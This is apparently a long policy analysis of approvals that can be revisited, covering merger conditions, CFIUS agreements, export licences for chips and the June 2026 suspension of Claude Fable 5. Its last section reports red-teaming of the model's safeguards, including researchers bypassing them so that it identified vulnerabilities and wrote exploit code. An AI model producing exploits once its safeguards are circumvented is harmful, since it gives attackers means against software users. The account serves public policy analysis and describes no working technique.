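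The policy gives scientists limited help in predicting how officials will interpret it. It describes research as having "the potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it doesn't define the "substantial risk" that leads to an outright ban. One expert might consider a 2% chance substantial, while another might set the threshold at 20%. Since the penalties also cover failing to recognise dangerous research, a cautious university may stop any research it is unsure about.

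The projects that the government paused in 2025 suggest that this worry is reasonable. According to Huxiu, about half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Officials may have flagged so many tuberculosis projects because researchers often study how the bacterium becomes drug-resistant, and drug resistance is one of the listed outcomes. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

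Supporters of a broad trigger can reply that a pandemic could kill millions, so some false alarms are worth tolerating. Suppose a funder has 5,000 projects, and five of them will unexpectedly produce something dangerous. A trigger that catches all five but also flags 1% of the others would stop about 50 harmless projects, or ten for every dangerous one. If experts can clear a harmless project within a week, its scientists lose little time. The same trigger does much more harm if projects wait for more than a year, because grants run out and trained staff leave.

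Narrow definitions would reduce false alarms, but they would also miss more of the unexpected results the trigger is meant to catch. Fast review makes each false alarm less disruptive without missing more of those results, and gives scientists less reason to keep quiet about a doubtful one. The 2026 policy sets a timeline of about 90 days for decisions on ordinary proposals and 30 for urgent ones, but no time limit for deciding whether a scientist who has stopped work midway may start again.

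## Merger conditions and the power to reopen a cleared deal

Competition authorities try to judge large mergers before they happen, because a merger is usually harder to undo than an experiment is to stop. Merged companies soon share offices, software and customers, and separating them again can take years.

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then wait, usually for 30 days. An agency with concerns can demand more documents, which extends the wait, and can ask a court to block the deal. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge, although neither agency has formally declared the deal lawful. The European Commission, by contrast, issues a written decision.

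Merger reviewers have to predict the behaviour of a company that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether it could raise prices, and whether rivals would undercut it if it did. After the merger, the company hires new managers and enters new markets, while its rivals grow or go bankrupt. Unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule after approval, a merged company can also study the conditions of its clearance and look for ways around them.

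### Selling a business or promising to behave

If reviewers object to only part of a deal, they can approve the deal with conditions. A structural condition changes what the merged company owns, usually by making it sell a business (a divestiture). A conduct condition restricts how the company behaves. If two supermarket chains with shops in the same town want to merge, reviewers could make them sell one of the shops (a structural condition) or promise not to raise prices there (a conduct condition).

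After a sale, the authority has little left to check as long as the buyer stays in business, but it has to check a promise about prices for as long as the promise lasts. Authorities often appoint an outside monitor, whom the company pays but who reports to the agency, and they require regular compliance reports. FTC merger orders typically expire after ten years, and a company that violates one can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 a day. Conduct conditions also exist outside merger law. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained some from OpenAI before it restructured in 2025.

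The economist John Kwoka argues in *Conduct Remedies, with 2020 Hindsight* (2020) that these conditions have a basic flaw, because they require a company to act against its own interests and so give it a reason to evade them. They are also hard to write. When Google bought the flight-search company ITA in 2011, the Justice Department wanted to stop staff from misusing the confidential information of Google's rivals. But people who change jobs still remember what they learned, so the settlement let employees use whatever they retained in their "unaided memory" unless they had memorised it on purpose, which seems hard for a monitor to check.

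### How often the conditions work

In 2017, the FTC published a study of all 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 through 2012. For 50 of them, staff prepared case studies based on interviews with buyers of divested businesses, competitors and customers. They generally counted a divestiture as a success if the buyer maintained the competition that had existed before the merger. For the other 39 orders, many of them in the drug industry, staff relied on questionnaires or on information the agency already had.

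More than 80% of the case-study orders succeeded, but the results varied by type:

| Condition | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sale of an ongoing business | All |
| Sale of a limited package of assets | About 70% |
| Conditions on vertical mergers, mostly about conduct | All four |

A vertical merger joins a company with its supplier or customer. The gap between the first two rows makes sense because the buyer of an ongoing business also gets its staff and suppliers, while the buyer of a few factories or brands has to build the rest of the business. FTC (2017) concluded that its process was generally effective but could be improved in some areas.

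The perfect score for vertical mergers is weak evidence that conduct conditions work, because even if half of all such conditions failed, four in a row would succeed about one time in 16. The FTC was also evaluating its own remedies. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* notes that the study period ended just before two prominent failures. In 2013, the FTC let Hertz buy the rival car rental company Dollar Thrifty if Hertz sold a smaller brand, and in 2015 it let Albertsons buy the supermarket chain Safeway if the companies sold some stores. In both cases, a buyer of the divested business went bankrupt within a year. Haggen, the buyer in the Albertsons case, had 18 supermarkets before it took on 146 more. Albertsons later bought back 33 of the stores it had sold.

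For the 39 orders without case studies, the FTC counted a divestiture as successful if the business or product was still operating, according to *Defining Remedy Success* by the FTC economist David Osinski (2020). This is a weak test, because a business can keep operating without competing much.

Osinski also describes a merger remedy that looks successful by one reasonable standard and unsuccessful by another. When the casino company Pinnacle bought its rival Ameristar in 2013, the FTC made Pinnacle sell a casino in St. Louis. That casino did worse after the sale, so the sale may not have fully replaced the lost competition. But gamblers placed more bets in the city overall, and the merged company's casinos did not noticeably raise their prices, so customers probably gained.

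Perlman (2021) reports in *FTC's Chopra Knocks Agency's Merger Remedies Study* that in October 2021 the departing FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra urged colleagues to consider rescinding the 2017 study. The main evidence on the other side is also disputed. Kwoka combined many studies of past mergers and found that remedies, especially conduct conditions, were not preventing enough harm. Simons (2020), then the FTC's chairman, called this an important contribution but said that two of the agency's economists had raised serious questions about it. Osinski, one of the two, thinks it unrealistic to expect prices never to rise after a merger, even under good enforcement. In 2020, he knew of only three studies that looked back specifically at merger remedies, all about divestitures. Most knowledge of conduct conditions therefore comes from individual cases.

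### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

The best-known of these cases began in 2010, when Ticketmaster, the dominant seller of concert tickets in the United States, merged with Live Nation, a very large concert promoter. Promoters help decide where a tour will play, so the Justice Department worried that the merged company would offer Live Nation's concerts only to venues that sold tickets through Ticketmaster.

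The Justice Department allowed Live Nation and Ticketmaster to merge under a ten-year consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Besides some structural conditions, the decree prohibited the company from requiring venues to use Ticketmaster to get its concerts and from retaliating against venues that chose another ticket seller. But it also let the company bundle its services and use its business judgment. If a venue switched to a rival and then lost a concert, someone would have to show that Live Nation had meant to punish the venue and had not simply found a better deal elsewhere.

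In January 2020, the Justice Department told the court that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the decree since shortly after it took effect. According to Kwoka, Live Nation argued that the ban on withholding "Live Nation Entertainment Events" meant only that it could not withhold all of its events, so it was free to withhold some. The department said this contradicted the decree's plain language, but it sought no penalty for past conduct. It rewrote the clause, extended the decree by about five years, and added a monitor and larger fines for future violations. Live Nation agreed to the new terms, so no court ruled on who was right.

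The Justice Department and a group of states sued to break up Live Nation in May 2024. The trial began in March 2026, and the department settled a week later. Under the terms described in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster but sell 13 venues, limit ticketing fees at its own amphitheatres to 15%, and accept another eight years of the ban on retaliation. The department would again be relying on a ban that it said the company had violated for a decade.

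Most of the states carried on without the department and won. On April 15, the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues and that Live Nation had done the same with large amphitheatres. It also found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. According to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*, Live Nation estimated the damages at less than $150 million before the tripling that the law requires. Even the tripled amount would be under 2% of the company's 2024 revenue of roughly $23 billion.

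The jury was deciding whether the company had broken monopoly law, not whether it had violated the decree, so the department's 2020 account remains the most direct evidence that the conditions failed. A better-drafted decree might have done more, but the company had a financial reason to test the limits of any wording, and the department took almost ten years to respond.

As of late November 2026, the judge had yet to decide whether the federal settlement is in the public interest. The states want the court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation, and a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, with appeals lasting into 2028. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports the Justice Department's argument that its settlement would help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. The department may be right about the timing, but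 the states doubt that the deal serves the public. Houghton reports that they are urging the judge to examine White House contacts that Live Nation disclosed only in October, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive.

### Challenging a deal decades later

A regulator that regrets clearing a merger can challenge the deal itself, not just enforce the conditions it attached. Under the 1976 law that created the US merger notification system, an agency's failure to act on a deal does not bar it from challenging that deal later, and the law sets no time limit for doing so.

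A 1957 Supreme Court decision had already allowed a very late challenge. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of the shares in General Motors (GM), before any system for reviewing mergers existed. GM grew into the largest car maker in the world and bought about two-thirds of its paint and similar finishes from du Pont. The government sued in 1949, some 30 years after the purchase.

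The Court ruled for the government by four votes to two. It held that the government can sue whenever a shareholding threatens to harm competition, even if the danger was not apparent at the time of the purchase. The government had to show a reasonable probability of harm at the time it sued. It did not have to prove that du Pont had planned to harm competition, and the Court accepted that the executives had acted honourably. In 1961, the Court ordered du Pont to give up all its GM shares, which took until 1965.

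The FTC had much less success against Meta, which owns Facebook. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC allowed both deals. In December 2020, it sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, November 2025), Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC. The crucial legal issue was timing. The FTC had sued under a provision that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and it argued that an old violation should be enough if the harm continued. Boasberg replied that such a system might be sensible, but Congress had not enacted it. The FTC had to prove that Meta currently had monopoly power.

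By then, the apps had changed. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos, many from strangers, much as they would on TikTok or YouTube. Once Judge Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta's share of the market was too small for a monopoly. He never decided whether the purchases had been anticompetitive when Facebook made them.

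The FTC has appealed. Meta answered in August, again stressing how few posts now come from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

In both cases, the court looked at the market long after the purchase. This helped the government against du Pont, because GM had become a much more important customer by 1949, but hurt it against Meta, which had gained strong competitors by 2025. The government also had to prove only a probable future harm against du Pont, while the FTC had to prove an existing monopoly because it sued Meta under monopoly law rather than merger law. A merger claim might not have solved the timing problem, however. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* points out that the merger law is also written in the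 present and future tenses.

Delay is a particular problem in fast-moving industries. The FTC's case took almost five years to reach a ruling. If the agency had sued in 2013 and the case had taken just as long, the ruling would have come in 2018, the year TikTok arrived in the United States. Because it sued in 2020, the FTC had to prove its case in a market that TikTok had already changed. Even if the Instagram purchase reduced competition for several years, the ruling leaves the FTC with no remedy.

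### Misleading the reviewers

The European Commission also cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission investigated and found that such matching had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known.

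In May 2017, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the 2014 review of its WhatsApp acquisition. EU law lets the Commission revoke a clearance that rests on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible. But the Commission left this clearance in place because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match users' accounts across the two services, and had still seen no serious threat to competition.

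So the false answer had not changed the result, which is a reasonable ground for leaving the clearance in place. But the fine may not deter the next company, because it was less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. A company that expected an honest answer to block its deal might accept a fine of that size. The threat of revocation is much more serious, if companies believe the Commission would carry it out.

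### Foreign buyers and national security

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, conducts another kind of review. It examines whether a foreign investor could use an American company to harm national security. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. Most investors can choose whether to notify CFIUS.

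The conditions usually take the form of a mitigation agreement. A foreign buyer might agree to keep customer data in the United States, let the government approve certain directors, and pay for an outside auditor. CFIUS was monitoring more than 200 such agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2023. In February 2025, President Trump directed officials to move away from open-ended agreements and to prefer specific actions that a company can complete by a set date. Compliance would be easier to check, but a company that will hold customer data for as long as it operates can't finish protecting it by a set date.

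Clearance from CFIUS is more final than clearance from the FTC. CFIUS can reopen a deal if a party gave it false or misleading information about something important, or left out important information. It can also do so if the company materially breaches its mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate. A change in the business or the wider world is not enough. If CFIUS cleared the purchase of a small software company that later built one of the world's most capable AI models, it could not reopen the deal because of the model alone.

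Investors who never notify CFIUS don't get this protection. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, without seeking a review. CFIUS later objected, reportedly because of the personal data Grindr held, and Kunlun agreed in 2019 to sell the app. The protection therefore gives investors a reason to notify CFIUS, which a voluntary system needs.

CFIUS can impose penalties for breaches that don't justify reopening a deal, though it rarely did so until recently. In August 2024, it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German. T-Mobile had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. CFIUS found that it had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had reported some incidents late. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said had affected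 information from a small number of law enforcement requests. Another company paid $8.5 million after its main shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving vacant the security director post that its agreement required.

Since late December 2024, the maximum penalty for breaching an agreement with CFIUS has been $5 million, the value of the deal, or the value of the party's stake in the American business, whichever is greatest. The $5 million figure was previously $250,000. For a large deal, CFIUS can now threaten a painful penalty without having to break up the company.

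### Should a clearance be final?

A company has less reason to invest in a business it buys if it expects to lose that business once it becomes successful. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it, and Facebook then spent years adding features and connecting it to its own systems. Undoing a merger can also harm customers and staff who had no part in the original decision. Two justices dissented in the du Pont case on similar grounds, warning that an honest and lawful purchase could become illegal because of later, unforeseen events.

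How much this matters depends on how often authorities reopen deals. Suppose a merger would save two companies $100 million, but a later break-up would cost them $500 million. With a 1% chance of a break-up, the expected cost is $5 million, and the merger is still worthwhile. With a 25% chance, the expected cost is $125 million, and the companies would abandon a merger that may well have been harmless. US agencies seldom challenge deals they have already let through. Facebook's investment in Instagram also suggests that the risk does not deter companies much, because the law already allowed a late challenge when Facebook bought the app.

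If reviewers could never revisit a decision, they would have a reason to block more deals at the start, including some that would have turned out well. The company also usually knows more about its plans than the reviewers do, and it would benefit from hiding the worrying ones if the decision could not be reopened. The CFIUS rules address this incentive by protecting only investors who were honest and kept their promises. But under those rules the government cannot reopen a deal when an honest investor's company becomes dangerous for reasons nobody predicted.

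A deadline for challenging mergers is another compromise. Canada's competition authority generally has one year after a merger closes to challenge it, or three years if the companies did not notify the authority. Companies can invest with confidence once the deadline passes, and the authority has a reason to act while the evidence is fresh and the businesses are still easy to separate. But a deadline works badly for dangers that develop slowly. Under a three-year limit, the US government would have had to challenge du Pont's purchase of GM shares by 1922, long before it saw a reason to.

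## Export licences that can be narrowed or revoked

The US government can narrow or revoke an export licence at any time, without proving wrongdoing. No other approval described so far is as easy to revoke, but revoking a licence does not bring back goods that have already left the country.

Export licences mostly concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a translation program can also help design a missile. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences.

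### What a licence covers

A licence normally covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. If a company has a licence to send ten lasers to a hospital in Vietnam for eye surgery, the hospital can't pass them on to an engineering firm. For physical goods, the licence also limits the quantity and value. It generally lasts four years.

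BIS can add conditions to a licence, such as forbidding resale, requiring regular reports on where the goods are, or obliging the buyer to admit inspectors. The exporter has to tell the buyer about these conditions in writing, and some licences require a signed acknowledgement. This makes the exporter partly responsible for a customer it may have little control over.

eCFR's *General instructions for license applications* treats the applicant's answers as continuing statements of fact, so the exporter must immediately report any material change from them while the licence is valid, even if all the goods have shipped. A few listed changes, such as a lower price or a new address for the buyer in the same country, need no report. Most others require a replacement licence. If one of the named companies has a new owner, the exporter should submit a new application.

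Lying on an export licence application is riskier than lying was for Facebook in the WhatsApp review. A licence obtained with a false statement counts as void from the day BIS issued it, so every shipment made under it was unlicensed.

### Revocation without a violation

Until 2011, the regulation mentioned revoking a licence when someone had broken the export rules or was about to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted those words that March, explaining in *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that the government might also want to stop a licensed export for other reasons, including foreign policy. BIS made the change without inviting comments, arguing that a delay could let through exports the government wanted to prevent.

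BIS can now revise, suspend or revoke any licence "in whole or in part, without notice". If the goods are already at sea, it can order their return or have them unloaded at a port on the way. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists another fast option, the temporary denial order, which can cut a company off from US exports for months at a time.

The FDA needed four years to remove Makena after its trial failed, partly because the company was entitled to a hearing. Exporters have much weaker protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts overturn unreasonable decisions. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims.

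There is a reasonable argument for this difference. If BIS wrongly revokes a licence, a company loses a sale, but if it wrongly leaves one in place, a hostile army may get equipment that nobody can recover. The argument is weaker when a company has built a product line or factory around the licence.

### "Is informed" letters

Most goods don't require a licence for most destinations, so BIS often has no licence to revoke. It can close this gap by telling a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

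For chips, the power comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS can use it when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in one of several listed uses, such as a Chinese supercomputer, without having to show that this has happened or probably will. An official can give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

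The letter is the strongest of several private warnings that BIS describes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024):

| Letter | What it tells the company | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | These foreign firms may be passing goods to places of concern | Look for warning signs before selling to them |
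| Red flag | One of your customers may have passed on your goods illegally | Resolve the concern, apply for a licence or drop the sale |
| "Is informed" | This export now needs a licence | Apply, and not export without approval |

A company that ignores an "is informed" letter faces the same civil and criminal penalties as any other unlicensed exporter.

These letters can cover goods that needed no licence the day before. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, before it issued broad public rules on chip exports to China that October. BIS can wait until it sees a worrying sale and then stop the next one, whereas the EPA has to define a significant new use of a chemical before anyone starts it.

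### Nvidia's H20 chip

The best-known recent use of this power concerned the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier US limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that officials said on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, report that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

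The government had changed its mind about how much risk to accept from chips like the H20, which Nvidia hadn't altered, and it could act on this within days. Nvidia first expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it no longer needed (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

Three months later, the government reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the reversal was part of a trade deal in which the United States obtained rare-earth magnets from China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. This was odd because the export control law forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

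Sales barely recovered, because Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying the H20. H20 revenue was about $50 million in the quarter NVIDIA reported in November 2025, roughly 1% of its level in the spring, according to a summary of the earnings call.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Within eight months, the government had gone from blocking the H20 as a supercomputer risk to permitting a chip about six times as powerful. A BIS rule in January 2026 set conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on the volume sold to China relative to American sales.

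Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then began admitting some of the chips case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each buyer's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China. In its August forecast for the following quarter, NVIDIA assumed no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China.

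There is a case for these reversals, since selling China older chips may keep its companies dependent on American suppliers, and the United States needs the magnets. But a licensing system can't give companies a reliable idea of what counts as dangerous if the answer depends on what else is under negotiation. Political pressure can also affect individual applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) had criticised the previous administration for "rubber-stamped" licences.

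### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, using American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of that equipment in October 2022, it gave both companies temporary exemptions. In 2023 it replaced these with open-ended permissions under a scheme for "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to the plants without a licence for each order.

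BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw these permissions, effective December 31. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. At the end of December, the government instead approved equipment shipments for each company for 2026.

This use of the power was gentler than the H20 letter, because the companies had four months' warning and their plants never had to close. The annual approvals also make officials review the plants every year, which the old permissions did not. But the companies have to plan factories that will operate for decades around a permission that lasts twelve months, and each renewal gives the US government another chance to ask for something in return.

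The government has this leverage because chip plants need a constant supply of parts, repairs and new machines. A finished AI chip needs much less from its maker. If BIS revokes a licence for 100,000 chips after 60,000 have shipped, it blocks the remaining 40,000, but the buyer can keep using the first 60,000 for years.

### The reactor that Canada gave India

The classic failure of this kind began in 1956, when Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor. The United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, but neither supplier secured the right to international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which now carries out such inspections, did not yet exist.

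The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. Running a reactor on natural uranium turns some of the fuel into plutonium, and India built a plant nearby to separate it. In 1971, the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that using Canadian-supplied material in a nuclear explosion would make Canada reassess its cooperation with India. On May 18, 1974, India tested a device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

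India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals. The agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful", and Canada had no practical way to enforce its own interpretation.

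Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

The test led the main supplier countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer of listed nuclear items had to promise explicitly not to use them in any nuclear explosive, accept international inspections, and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. From 1992, the group generally required a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to inspection, not just the imported equipment. These rules dealt with the faults in the 1956 agreement but depended on governments applying them consistently. In 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from the 1992 requirement.

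### Checking goods overseas

BIS tries to avoid repeating Canada's mistake by sending officers to see whether goods are where they should be, in visits called end-use checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), a proposal to hire more officers, reports over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned.

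If those 11 did all the checks, each made about 127 a year, or more than two a week, often in several countries. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, so it made about three checks for every 100 applications. This comparison is rough because one licence can cover many shipments and officers also check goods that needed no licence.

BIS is trying to expand its overseas staff. Axios (2025) reported that Kessler wanted 30 export control officers abroad, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved a bill in April to increase their number. In July 2026, Kessler said that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a category that may be broader than export control officers, and asked for money to raise that to 65. He said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

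Even a careful inspector can miss a diversion, because a buyer can show them a full server room and sell the servers a month later. A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any chips, and the export rules don't generally prohibit such rentals.

The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, involves both problems. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted its chips. The investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, but inspectors who found every chip in place would still not learn who was using them or for what. Kessler says prosecutors have charged three people in a separate case over a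 multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

Penalties can deter some violations that inspectors would miss. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil fine was about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever was higher. Peters considered this too low. A smuggler who makes a $50 million profit on $100 million of chips risks a $200 million fine, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above one in four. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American prosecutors can reach.

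BIS has also hesitated to restrict chips already installed abroad. In 2026, it issued guidance on which overseas sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require legitimate data centres to stop using such chips. That was probably sensible, since shutting them down would have disrupted many innocent customers. AI models with public weights are even harder to restrict after release, because nobody can count the copies.

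### The case for secrecy

BIS presents its private letters as an answer to the "evolving tactics" of adversaries. A front company could learn from a public notice that officials have identified it, and the people behind it could set up another within days. Publishing the evidence might also expose an informant or an intercepted message. The export control law also generally keeps companies' licence applications confidential, because they can contain trade secrets.

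These are good reasons to withhold names and evidence, at least for a while, but they don't always explain what BIS withholds. In 2024, it sent exporters a list of nearly 700 foreign suppliers that might be diverting goods to Russia. Many of them already appeared in a public database, but BIS would not say why it had not published its own list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024).

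Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of an "is informed" letter. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor that has not received one may lawfully sell the same product to the same customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objects that the unpublished order Anthropic received in June 2026 left other companies guessing whether their models were next.

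Congress could require more openness without giving up speed. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in April, would require BIS to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving any licence to export advanced chips to China and certain other countries. BIS would have to send them the proposed licence, including its conditions, and explain how it could verify and enforce those conditions. The bill would also cancel all existing licences of this kind, including those whose holders had complied.

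The 30-day wait would apply only to approvals, so BIS could still block an export the same day. Congress could similarly let "is informed" letters take effect at once but expire after, say, six months unless BIS had published a rule or privately given the committees its reasons. Officials would then have to justify a restriction to someone outside the department before making it permanent.

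## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department imposing a licence requirement on the model. Such letters had mostly concerned chips and chip-making equipment. Anthropic switched the model off worldwide that night. The shutdown is the nearest thing yet to a suspended approval for a frontier model, although Fable 5 had no formal approval.

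### From the executive order to the release

Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary model reviews. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

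The White House order left open the possibility that a company would need permission to release a model, although a company could easily have read the order as promising otherwise. The disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only that section, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give to a department, including the Commerce Department's export powers. Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9.

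Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model that day. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that redirect most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Outsiders had tested these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme produced no "universal" jailbreak, one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said such jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also says the US government took part in the testing, but no official was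 responsible for approving the result.

### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

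The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and applied "until further notice". Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

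The Commerce Department did not publish the order. The public first learned of it from Anthropic, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published a leaked copy on June 16. The letter cited a rule about goods that could help foreign military intelligence, but did not explain what the models could do for a foreign army or mention what officials had learned since June 9. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick was concerned about China and Russia.

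Talks followed almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote again that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic could restore access for a list of approved organisations and its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, which may explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

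The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes these terms, which also cover Anthropic's future models.

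### What had changed since June 9

As far as anyone has reported, the model's weights had not changed. Someone had discovered a way to bypass its safeguards, so the danger had been there from the start. How serious it was depends on whether the bypass gave people anything they could not get elsewhere.

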